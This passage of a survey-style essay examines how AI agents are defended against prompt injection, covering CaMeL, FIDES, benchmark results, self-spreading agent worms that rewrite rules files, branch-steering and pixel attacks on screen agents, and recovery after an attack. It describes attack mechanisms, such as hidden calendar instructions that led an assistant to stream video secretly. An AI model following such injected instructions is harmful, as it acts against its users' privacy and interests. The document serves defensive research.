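*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents in a small formal programming language, includes a similar program that takes an email address from untrusted text and sends a message to it. An injection can't change the message's subject or body. More generally, changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that the system labels as trusted. This guarantee doesn't cover the address, because it comes from the untrusted text.

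CaMeL therefore also checks the data flow. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before it sends the email, it runs a policy, which is a short Python function that looks at the proposed tool call and its labels and either allows or denies it. The developer has to decide what this function should require, and each obvious choice has a drawback:

- It could require that the recipient already has permission to read the notes. This blocks the attacker's outside address, but the attacker could still replace Priya with Tom, who may also read them.
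- It could require the address to come from a trusted source, such as Mara's own request. This blocks both attacks, but it also blocks the honest version of the task, because Priya's real address comes from the notes too.
- It could ask Mara to confirm the recipient. This works if she remembers who was supposed to get the notes and reads the question carefully.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan and that the interpreter won't make a tool call that the policy forbids. It doesn't guarantee that the name is right. Its threat model also excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text, such as a false summary.

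CaMeL causes a fairly small loss of utility on AgentDojo. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of the tasks with the o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

### FIDES and step-by-step planning

CaMeL's planning model has to plan the whole task in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. After each tool call, the planner can read any trusted parts of the result. The software replaces the untrusted parts with variable names, which the planner can pass to other tools without seeing their contents. If the planner opens an untrusted variable, the system treats its later decisions as untrusted too.

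FIDES checks each tool call against policies built from two basic rules. The agent may take an action with consequences only if the decision and its inputs are trusted, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for particular inputs, for example by allowing a message to contain untrusted text but requiring the choice of recipient to be trusted. Under that policy, FIDES would block the agent from sending Mara's notes to an address found inside them.

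Some decisions have to depend on untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar entry. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. The planner sees this one-bit answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details, which go into the calendar without passing through the planner. An attacker could still create a false meeting but couldn't give the planner a new instruction.

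Small answers can add up, though. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. An attacker who controlled all of the answers could considerably influence a long task, although the planner would still choose the questions.

The formal guarantee of FIDES is called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the agent's stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in confidential information. Let g be the effect of a particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that

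if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means that the two versions look the same to someone who can see only public data. The same steps must therefore have the same public effects whatever the confidential data contains.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from seeing which steps the agent takes. If the agent visits a company's website only when a confidential file mentions a merger with that company, the visit may reveal the merger. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would rule out almost all publicly visible actions after the agent had read something confidential. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL has a related weakness, which its designers demonstrated with two working leaks.

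### What FIDES costs on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with no attack, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how many injections succeeded in a separate test with attacks, whose results the researchers checked by hand.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
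| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four environments, utility falls from about 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with its policies. Adding the policy checks to the ordinary agent lowers its utility to about 42%, because once it has read anything untrusted, all its later decisions count as untrusted. Hiding data behind variables therefore recovers only a small part of the lost utility.

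Agents built on better models lose fewer tasks to the defence. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, mainly because o1 was better at using the variables. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose fewer still. But no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. For example, several of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these by design.

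Costa and colleagues got the zeros in the last column using policies they wrote themselves, and they didn't count actions the policies allowed, such as posting a Slack message without a link, as successful attacks. AgentDojo's own checker counted three successful injections against FIDES with policy checks.

AgentDojo doesn't provide labels, so the researchers also had to add them. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do this for its own data, because it doesn't know where future attacks will appear. Labelling too little as untrusted can let attacks through, while labelling too much limits what the agent can do. FIDES also treats all tool descriptions as trusted, so an attacker who poisons one is outside its threat model.

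### Design patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest building agents for particular jobs instead of trying to make a general agent safe. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. Their basic principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that at least partly achieve this.

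| Pattern | What limits the agent | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
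| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variable names | Corrupt the text behind a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database query, if it is in the prompt |

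Map-reduce suits tasks like finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included by mistake, as they could by submitting a fake invoice, but the file can't make the agent open or send other files.

In these patterns, the developer builds much of the policy into the design by choosing the actions, the permitted answers and what each model sees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the patterns through ten case studies, which don't give a utility figure for AgentDojo, but the CaMeL paper reports one for the code-then-execute pattern. Costa and colleagues also tested a very strict agent that passed untrusted results along as variables and had no quarantined model to read them. No injections succeeded against it, even without policy checks, but it completed only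 about 46% of tasks on average.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

All of these designs protect the agent by limiting the influence of untrusted text, but people often use an agent so that it will act on what it reads. Mara may want it to follow the instructions in Tom's last email, pay the amount on a bill or fix a program according to a bug report. An agent that planned everything in advance would struggle to follow Tom's instructions or fix the program, and to pay the bill it would have to use an amount and an account number supplied by someone else.

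Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this rarely matters for email and calendar assistants, where they consider it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. But in one of their examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The agent can plan in advance to search the inbox and send a reply, but the sender decides what it searches for. They acknowledge that an injection in that email could make the agent look up extra sensitive information and hide it in the reply using invisible characters.

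Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, argue that earlier benchmarks largely miss this problem because the user's prompt already determines what the agent should do, so a defence can score well by ignoring most of what the agent reads. They reviewed 41 published defences and judged that, without a person's help, 34 of them, including CaMeL, couldn't handle tasks that depend on what the agent reads. They thought the other seven, including FIDES, could.

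Their benchmark, AgentPI, has five types of task, each with a matching attack:

- **Choosing a tool.** The user names the tool for the next step, such as one that checks a balance. The attack makes the agent use another, such as one that transfers money.
- **Filling in a value.** The agent takes an account number or file name from an earlier result, and the attacker changes it.
- **Following a condition.** The user tells the agent to do one thing or another depending on what it finds. The attacker supplies a false fact, such as a made-up weather report.
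- **Making a calculation.** The agent has to find the lowest price, for example, and the attack interferes with the comparison.
- **Following delegated instructions.** The user tells the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the attacker adds a command to the file.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. The best, including Progent, nearly eliminated attacks on the choice of tool and on delegated instructions. Progent checks each tool call against rules on which tools and inputs the agent may use. But even the stronger defences did little against false values, false conditions and corrupted calculations, which can lead an agent to pay the wrong account while using the right tool with the right permissions.

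Progent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack, although the review had judged it able to handle such tasks. It took less time than the undefended agent, but only because it often refused and stopped early.

The benchmark is limited because it tested GPT-4o-mini, which was already a small, old model, and didn't include CaMeL or FIDES. Some of the attacks would also fool a careful person. For example, if the only available weather report is false, information-flow rules can't help the agent work out whether it will rain. A label can show that a stranger wrote the report, but the agent still has to rely on it, find another source or ask the user.

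Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. These make up only 5% of the workspace tasks but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Nobody knows whether the tasks people give real agents have similar proportions.

### How defenders answer the objection

Advocates of isolation can reply that many decisions need only a little untrusted information. FIDES, for example, reduces three emails to a yes or no, and a longer list of choices could include scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This works when someone can list the possible actions in advance, but it doesn't help with a request like "do what Tom asks", because Tom could ask for almost anything.

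According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL and another system, RTBAS, also ask the user to approve actions that depend on untrusted data. Labels can make these requests more informative. For example, the software could tell Mara that the recipient's address came from the shared notes and not from her contacts. But people stop paying attention if an agent asks too often, and approval is harder on a phone or by voice than on a full screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a vigilant user could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

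Foerster and other researchers question how much real tasks depend on untrusted data. A task may seem to require constantly reading that data even when a good planner could predict the main possibilities and write a branch for each. They tested this on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where isolation seems least likely to work.

### Agents that operate a screen

A screen-operating agent normally takes a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then takes another screenshot. A planner that isn't allowed to see the screen can't predict where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it.

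*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of agent. A planning model writes a complete program before the agent looks at anything. The program repeatedly queries a quarantined vision model about what is on the screen, checks whether a predicted condition holds, and takes the matching branch. For example, it might check for a cookie notice, close it if there is one, and continue either way. These programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

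Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in browsers, office programs and other desktop software. UI-TARS, a small open-weight model, completed 60 of the 339 automatically graded tasks without isolation. With an isolated planner, the system completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 when given three. They report an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but this counts the best of three attempts. The isolated version also benefited from a separate planning model, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of isolation alone.

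Larger models lost more performance under isolation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the graded tasks without isolation. The isolated version completed 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The claim that the system retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance is based on the five-attempt figure. Someone would have to recognise which of the five attempts had worked, and a wrong attempt that sends an email or deletes a file may be hard to undo. To save money, the researchers limited the undefended Claude to 15 steps per task, which lowered its score. The loss would look larger if measured against Claude's published performance with 50 steps.

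These results support part of the defenders' reply. Isolation is possible on a screen. The choice of planning model also affected results more than that of the model operating the screen, so better planners should help. The system used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. But a utility of 28% on the first attempt would be too low for most users.

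The attacker can also choose which branch of the plan the agent follows, without adding any action to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement on a web page imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

On AgentDojo, a policy might catch a similar attack by checking the labels on a tool call. Checking a click is much harder because it could log in, delete a file or open a malicious page, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues left out policies for this reason and tried two other checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the web page's underlying code. It recognised some advertisements, but failed when the code also imitated a cookie notice. The other used a second model to verify the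 answer, and it either missed attacks or blocked too many legitimate actions.

In a second attack, the researchers used gradients to make small changes to the pixels of an advertisement, so that the vision model returned the wrong place to click. The attack got past even their strongest check. Researchers have studied this kind of evasion attack on image classifiers for years. Isolation limits what the vision model can do when it makes a mistake, but the agent still depends on the model to read the screen correctly.

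### Adaptive tests outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most of these systems only against fixed attacks, as they once did with filters and adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues left systems that plan in advance out of their adaptive tests because they expected most attacks on those systems to fail.

If CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, an attacker cannot add a step to its plan by finding better wording. An adaptive attacker would instead target the parts without a guarantee, such as the values, the branches, the labels or the person who approves exceptions. Branch steering is a successful attack of this kind.

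Narisetty and colleagues chose Progent for their own test. Its software enforces rules strictly, but a language model writes those rules from the user's request and can loosen them after reading new tool results. That model is an obvious target, because an injection that fools it could get a harmful action approved.

They wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. They ran it on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace environments, using the first eight user tasks in each and repeating the whole test three times. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, both powered the agent and wrote Progent's rules. The table gives averages over the three environments, in percent.

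| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Utility under attack | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent blocked most attacks, but it lowered utility by about 40% and required roughly 15 times as many model calls per task. The loss of utility is consistent with the AgentPI result, although the tasks and models differed.

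The adaptive result is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against a determined attacker. The attack used a single handwritten template rather than a search like the one Nasr and colleagues ran. It also did worse overall than the standard attack, probably because its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow it. In the workspace tests, the small model followed none of the injections even without Progent, so those cases provide no evidence about the defence. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company is building its own tools of this type, call the result preliminary and say that it doesn't establish that such defences are harder to break.

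They are more confident that companies can add some of these systems to existing agents, and they call the problem of adding such a defence to an unmodified agent solved, "at least in prototype". Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires a rewritten agent and FIDES needs its own planner. The tests of CaMeL, FIDES and Progent described here all use benchmarks with a few simulated accounts and a fixed set of tools. A company would have to write policies for its own tools and keep them up to date.

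It would also have to label its data correctly, because every guarantee depends on those labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Even trusting the user's own request can fail. If Mara copies a paragraph from a web page into her request, the software treats an injection in that paragraph as her instruction, and the planner can add it to the plan.

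## Agent threats with little tested protection

Most of the tests described so far give one agent one task, show it hostile text, and check soon afterwards whether the attacker succeeded. Deployed agents also send each other messages, combine many actions, read screens, and keep working for days after an attack. Research on classifiers helps little with these situations, except for screen reading, which exposes agents to the image attacks that the field first studied.

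### Instructions that spread between agents

When instructions in an attack fool a language model, its output can include those instructions, and another agent that reads the output may then be fooled too. An attack on a classifier can't spread this way because the classifier outputs only a label, which can't contain a copy of the attack.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested prompts that copy themselves from one agent to the next, using chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and the others worked on what it passed along. The hostile text told each agent to do something for the attacker and then repeat the text in its output. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, an attack without the copying step rarely got past the second agent. The copying attack still worked, though about 20% less often than when agents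 shared their full history.

A simulation of a small town had agents chat in random pairs. In a town of ten, the hostile text infected every agent by about the fifth round. The spread depended on the agents' memory system, which favoured memories that a model had rated as important. The hostile text normally scored about 2 out of 10 for importance and the infection died out, but when the text also manipulated the rating model, it scored 10 and spread.

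Lee and Tiwari's own defence labels each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone cut the attack success rate by only 5%. Adding a special mark to agents' messages stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers rewrote the attack. The label and the mark together stopped every handwritten attack, but Lee and Tiwari tested no other kind and warn that computer-generated attacks may succeed.

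The most thorough demonstration since then is *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which attacks OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves and connect to chat apps. The OpenClaw project reports more than 40,000 active copies. OpenClaw loads its operating rules from a text file into the prompt at the start of every session. The attack gets an agent to add the attacker's instructions to this file. The agent then follows them in each new session and tries to get other agents in its chat channels to add them to their own files.

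Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, ran them after a restart and passed them on. The success rate was 63% overall, ranging from 40% with the Kimi-K2.5 model to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The most effective route, a poisoned skill that one agent recommended to another, succeeded 82% of the time. In a separate test of chains of up to five agents, attacks through skills reached 4.8 agents on average, while attacks in ordinary messages reached 3.0 because each model reworded the text slightly, which weakened the attack.

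Warnings in the agent's own instructions protected it only partly. The strictest set forbade the agent to change its own files because of a message, web page or skill, and reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% on four of the models. The researchers also tested two controls outside the model. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each stage of the attack succeeded.

| Control | Agent saves the instructions | Instructions run after a restart | Agent passes them on |
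|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 71 | 76 |
| Restricted shell commands | 75 | 0 | 70 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting shell commands gave an overall attack success rate of zero, because a trial counted only if all three stages succeeded. But the agents were still infected and infected others. The sandbox did better because it runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the rules file when the session ends. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on, although many were templates rather than real installations.

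The result of zero with the sandbox may also hold only for attacks that need the rules file. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested a similar attack on three agent frameworks. On one of them, the attack could still spread when the agent couldn't write files, though it no longer survived a restart. Lee and Tiwari's attack spread through chains of agents without using files. A sandbox might therefore prevent lasting infections without stopping one that spreads within a single session.

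Zha and Wang's attack also passed between different frameworks without any changes. They have published few figures while the developers prepare fixes. Their defence, RTW-A, is based on the order of events. Write W(f) for saving untrusted text to a file f, R(f) for loading that file into the model, and A for a risky action. A lasting infection needs

W(f), then R(f), then A.

RTW-A refuses to load the file while the model can still take risky actions. If untrusted text arrives directly, for example in a message, RTW-A lets the model read it but then blocks risky actions. Zha and Wang prove that no attack can complete the sequence if RTW-A checks every such read and tracks everything derived from untrusted text.

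However, Zha and Wang count sending messages to other agents or outside systems as a risky action. Taken literally, this definition would stop Mara's agent from replying to any email it had read. They say that ordinary work continued in their tests, but they tested RTW-A on only one framework and give no figures for utility or speed.

An attacker can also target the software that coordinates a group of agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes attacks that manipulate the information agents exchange when coordinating their work, and reports that these attacks succeed on systems where ordinary injection fails.

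A useful experiment would measure how many new agents each infected agent infects. If an infected agent reaches k others per round and each attack succeeds with probability p, it infects kp others on average at first, and the outbreak shrinks if kp is below 1. With k = 5, p has to be below 20%. The strictest warnings in the OpenClaw tests left p at 37%, which gives an average of 1.85 new infections. A defence that cut p to 15% would be too weak to protect Mara's bank emails but could still stop an outbreak. The test should mix agents with different models and defences. Zhang and colleagues used fixed templates, but the attacker in this test should search for new wording whenever a defence blocks the old one.

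### Harm made of permitted actions

Suppose a company lets its agent pay emailed invoices of up to $500 without approval. An attacker sends ten fake invoices for $450 each, and the agent pays all $4,500 without breaking the rule. A limit on the daily total would prevent most of the loss, but someone would have to think of it in advance.

Other combinations are harder to anticipate. An agent with 20 tools can make 64 million (20⁶) different sequences of six calls, even before counting the different inputs each call can take. Nobody can review them all, so a rule has to cover a general property of a sequence, such as the total spent or who ends up with the data.

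Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware that works in several steps, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. getting hostile text into the prompt
2. overcoming the model's safeguards
3. finding out what the agent can access
4. surviving into later sessions
5. receiving new orders from the attacker
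6. spreading to other agents, programs or users
7. doing the intended harm

The paper counts how many of seven attack stages were used in each of 36 prominent incidents and studies. None of the three from 2023 used four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from the start of 2025 to January 2026. That makes 22 in total, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15. No attack used all seven stages. The trend is plausible, but researchers also tend to publish more elaborate attacks once the simple ones are familiar, so the figures don't measure how common such attacks are in practice.

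In one of the best demonstrations, instructions hidden in a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices and secretly stream video of the user. The instructions set a condition, and the assistant acted only when a later message met it. According to Brodt and colleagues, attackers developed this delaying technique to get around agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The assistant already had permission to read the calendar and control the devices.

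Removing permissions one at a time may not stop an attack. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging on one framework, their attack could no longer spread but still survived restarts. When they switched off file writing instead, it could spread but didn't survive restarts. Only switching off both stopped it completely, but this also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

Information-flow control is the most promising defence because its labels stay with data from one action to the next. If Mara's agent copied a salary table into a calendar event and invited a stranger, a check on the guest list could catch it. But labels don't help with the invoices, because the company has decided to let untrusted emails trigger small payments. Brodt and colleagues also list defences that compare each action with the user's goal or monitor for unusual behaviour, but they only rate these for cost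 and convenience and don't test them.

The field lacks a benchmark in which each action passes a check on its own but the run as a whole is harmful. It would need an equal number of similar-looking harmless runs, such as paying ten genuine invoices from ten suppliers, to show how much legitimate work a defence blocks. It should also record when the defence stops a harmful run, because stopping it at the tenth payment is much less useful than stopping it at the second.

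### Agents that read screens

An attacker can write an instruction inside an image, perhaps too faintly for a person to notice. The earliest example Brodt and colleagues list is from October 2023, when hidden text in an image changed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4V. SecPO's model has since resisted every such attack in tests.

An attacker can also change an image's pixels without adding any text, as Foerster and colleagues did with an advertisement to make an agent click in the wrong place. This is an evasion attack, so classifier defences should be more likely to work against it than against other attacks on agents.

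Adversarial training applies fairly directly. A developer with the vision model's weights can run projected gradient descent on the advertisement's pixels and train the model to click in the right place despite the changes. This would take a lot of compute, because a full high-definition screenshot contains about 6.2 million colour values, roughly 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the vision model is much larger than a CIFAR-10 classifier. The best CIFAR-10 model still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong, and a wrong click by an agent can delete a file or send a message.

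Randomized smoothing is less promising. An agent could vote on which button to press, using many noisy copies of the screenshot. With noise of σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible certified radius is about 1.6. A small advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels has 225,000 colour values. If the attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over all of them, each value moves by

1.6 / √225,000 ≈ 0.0034,

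or less than one step on the scale of 0 to 255. Standard attacks on CIFAR-10 are allowed 8 steps. Noise this strong would probably also make most of the text on the screen unreadable.

Both defences assume that the attacker makes small changes to an original image, but an advertiser can draw the whole advertisement. The advertisement that Foerster and colleagues disguised as a cookie notice needed no subtle changes to its pixels. Assuming a limit on where the attacker can draw would be more realistic. The browser can often identify which parts of a page come from other websites, so it could blank them out before the agent takes a screenshot. This would remove many advertisements, but not a stranger's comment or a seller's product photo, which a shopping agent may need to see.

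Researchers could test how much protection carries over from classifier defences to agents by running the same strong attack on several public agents, some with adversarially trained vision models and others with ordinary ones. The attacker would be able to change any pixels inside one rectangle on the screen. The results should include ordinary tasks completed as well as wrong clicks, since a model that never clicks on anything would resist every attack.

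### Finding and undoing the damage

The owner of a faulty classifier can repair it and rerun it on the same images, but an agent may already have sent emails, changed files and paid bills. If the hostile newsletter reaches Mara's agent on Monday evening and she discovers on Thursday evening that the agent forwarded her bank's message, she has to find out what else it did.

An investigator could mark every session in which the agent read the newsletter, then everything the agent wrote in those sessions, then every later session in which it read any of that, and so on until nothing new turns up. RTW-A's labels follow the same logic, but Zha and Wang use them to block actions rather than to clean up afterwards.

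This method finds everything the attack could have influenced, which may be far more than it did influence. Suppose the agent runs 20 sessions a day and loads one marked note in every session. All 60 sessions since it saved the note on Monday evening are then suspect, though the attack may have changed the outcome of only two. If Mara undid all 60, she would lose three days of work, but if she undid only the obviously strange ones, she might leave a copy of the instructions behind.

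The investigation also needs a log of the text that entered each prompt, since a list of tool calls wouldn't show which sessions had read the newsletter. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists audit trails too poor for a forensic review among the ways that agents fail. Detailed logs are also a risk, because they would hold copies of Mara's private messages.

After an attack, Mara can restore a file from a backup or delete a false calendar entry, and her bank may be able to recall a payment. But she can't take back a leaked email, and she has to replace any password or access key that the agent could read. Wiping the agent's memory may not be enough either. In several of the incidents that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, the attacker used the agent to install ordinary malware, which would remain on the computer.

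Restarting an infected agent doesn't remove hostile instructions from its rules file. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected OpenClaw agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the instructions were still in the file every time. The instructions ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the attack had arrived.

They studied clean-up only in a mathematical model of 40,000 agents, where cleaned agents can catch the infection again. In each round, every infected agent meets k others, each attack succeeds with probability p, and people clean a share γ of the infected agents. Their equations imply that the infection dies out only if

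γ > 1 − 1/(1 + kp).

With k = 5 and p = 0.40, the rate for the most resistant model, people would have to clean more than 67% of infected agents in every round to eliminate the infection. If they cleaned half, about 37% of all agents would stay infected. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because they apply laboratory success rates to real-world conditions and assume that nobody fixes the weakness during the cleanup. But they show why removing the hostile text without changing the agent's permissions may achieve little.

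Brodt and colleagues list 21 kinds of defence and classify three as ways to limit damage after an attack. One regularly resets the agent's memory, which deletes useful records along with hostile ones. Another checks for outputs that copy their inputs, a sign that an attack is spreading. The third plants unique strings in private data, so that an alarm goes off if they leave the system. None of the three identifies the files an attacked agent has changed or restores them.

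Researchers could test recovery by having agents do several days of simulated office work, hijacking some of them partway through, and then giving the logs to an investigator or a recovery program. Because the researchers would know exactly what the attack had changed, they could measure how much of the damage the investigator or program found, how much legitimate work the recovery undid, and whether the attack returned.

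### How much research each threat gets

Wang and colleagues, who also built the AgentPI benchmark, provide the most useful counts. They searched Google Scholar by hand for work on prompt injection and agent security up to 20 October 2025, left out papers on jailbreaks and general agent safety, and selected 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences.

Only two of the 37 attack papers target systems of several agents. Three of the 37 hide the attack in something people can't see but a model can read, and they target a coding agent and two document-review systems rather than agents that operate a screen. All 41 defences try to stop an attacker from changing what the agent does, and 17 also protect private data. None protects against attacks that keep an agent busy until it is useless or too expensive to run. Wang and colleagues sort the defences into those that work on text, on the model, and on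 the agent's actions as it runs, with no category for recovery.

Brodt and colleagues also found much more work on keeping hostile text out and resisting jailbreaks than on later stages of an attack. Their list includes three kinds of defence against spread to other agents or programs, three against remote control by the attacker, and seven against the final harm. It includes none for the stage of finding out what the agent can access.

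Neither survey has a separate category for harm from combinations of permitted actions. Their lists probably include some defences against such harm under other names, such as information-flow control.

The low counts partly reflect how the researchers searched. A paper on restoring files after an attack might use the terms "rollback" or "incident response" and never mention prompt injection, and a paper on misleading images might call them adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues' search also ended before either of the 2026 papers on self-spreading attacks appeared. Syed and colleagues searched more widely, in conference proceedings, publishers' libraries and government websites up to mid-2026, but they chose representative papers instead of counting them all. These surveys are therefore more reliable for showing that most research on defences concentrates on the first stages of an attack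 than for measuring how little addresses the later stages.

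## Why the gap exists: the competing explanations

Few papers may cover a threat because researchers have not reached it yet, or because they tried and found it hard to study. The same uncertainty applies to the whole gap between classifier defences and agent defences. Researchers, officials and companies give five explanations for it. Depending on which is right, the field should wait, lower its opinion of classifier defences, simplify its research problems, redesign the software around the model, or keep training better models.

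### Agent security is young

The most hopeful explanation is that agent research started late and will catch up:

1. Classifier research took years to mature. Researchers were attacking image classifiers by 2013, but AutoAttack and RobustBench appeared only in 2020.
2. Agent research began much later. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and AgentDojo from 2024.
3. Older security problems became manageable after programmers had worked on them for long enough. SQL injection, the web-form attack on databases, is now rare on websites. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that programmers beat SQL injection by separating commands from data, which nobody can do inside a language model. Optimists can reply that engineers can build the separation outside the model,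 as CaMeL does.
4. Agent defences should therefore mature too, given similar time and effort.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) draws a similar comparison with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and it runs in other visitors' browsers. It predicts that prompt injection will need the same kind of dedicated work. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had also suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future".

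David C now prefers a different comparison, the confused deputy. This is a program that has special permissions and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Mara's agent is allowed to send mail from her account and a stranger is not, but the stranger's email can get the agent to do it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nothing inside them separates Mara's request from the stranger's email. His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. He says there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix.

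The history of SQL injection is only partly reassuring, because the problem turned out to have a complete fix but still got worse for more than ten years. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but David C says it peaked around 2010, and websites became safer only after a decade of breaches had led to better default settings.

The field's youth also doesn't fully explain why many agent researchers tested new defences against fixed lists of attacks. Work on images had already made it well known that defences should be tested against attacks adapted to them. Inexperience may explain some of the weak testing, but good tests are also harder to build for text.

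### Classifiers are not safe either

Another view is that the gap looks large only because people think too highly of classifier defences:

1. Classifiers still fail against the simplest attacks after more than a decade of work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem and say that it remains largely unsolved. The best CIFAR-10 model still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong.
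2. Success on the toy problem often doesn't carry over to real ones. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that models trained to resist small pixel changes may fail when an attacker changes an image's colours or adds a patch.
3. People who rely on a defence mainly care whether it stops attacks. Knowing exactly how weak a defence is also has some value, but only if the tests resemble real attacks, which they rarely do.
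4. Both fields therefore leave users exposed, and the difference between them is smaller than it appears.

This is largely right about protection, but Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Because a decade of work on clearly defined problems produced so little, they expect work on problems without clear definitions to do worse.

A formula from Schwinn and colleagues helps show what classifier researchers know that agent researchers don't. They write the worst damage an attacker can do to an input x as

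δ*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x̃) ), over all x̃ in C(x),

where C(x) is the set of allowed changes to x, f is the model and d measures how far its output moves. (Here δ* is a change in the output, not in the image.) Nobody can usually calculate this maximum for a large model. But any attack gives a lower bound, because the true worst case is at least as bad as what the attack achieved, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

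Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 25 of 100 images, and a certificate proves that 60 of the others are safe. Between 25 and 40 images must then be vulnerable. If an attack hijacks an agent in 5 of 100 tasks and no certificate exists, anywhere from 5 to 100 tasks could be vulnerable. Schwinn and colleagues add that the two bounds are often far apart for real classifiers too, so the classifiers' advantage is smaller in practice than in this example.

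### Agent attacks are harder to study

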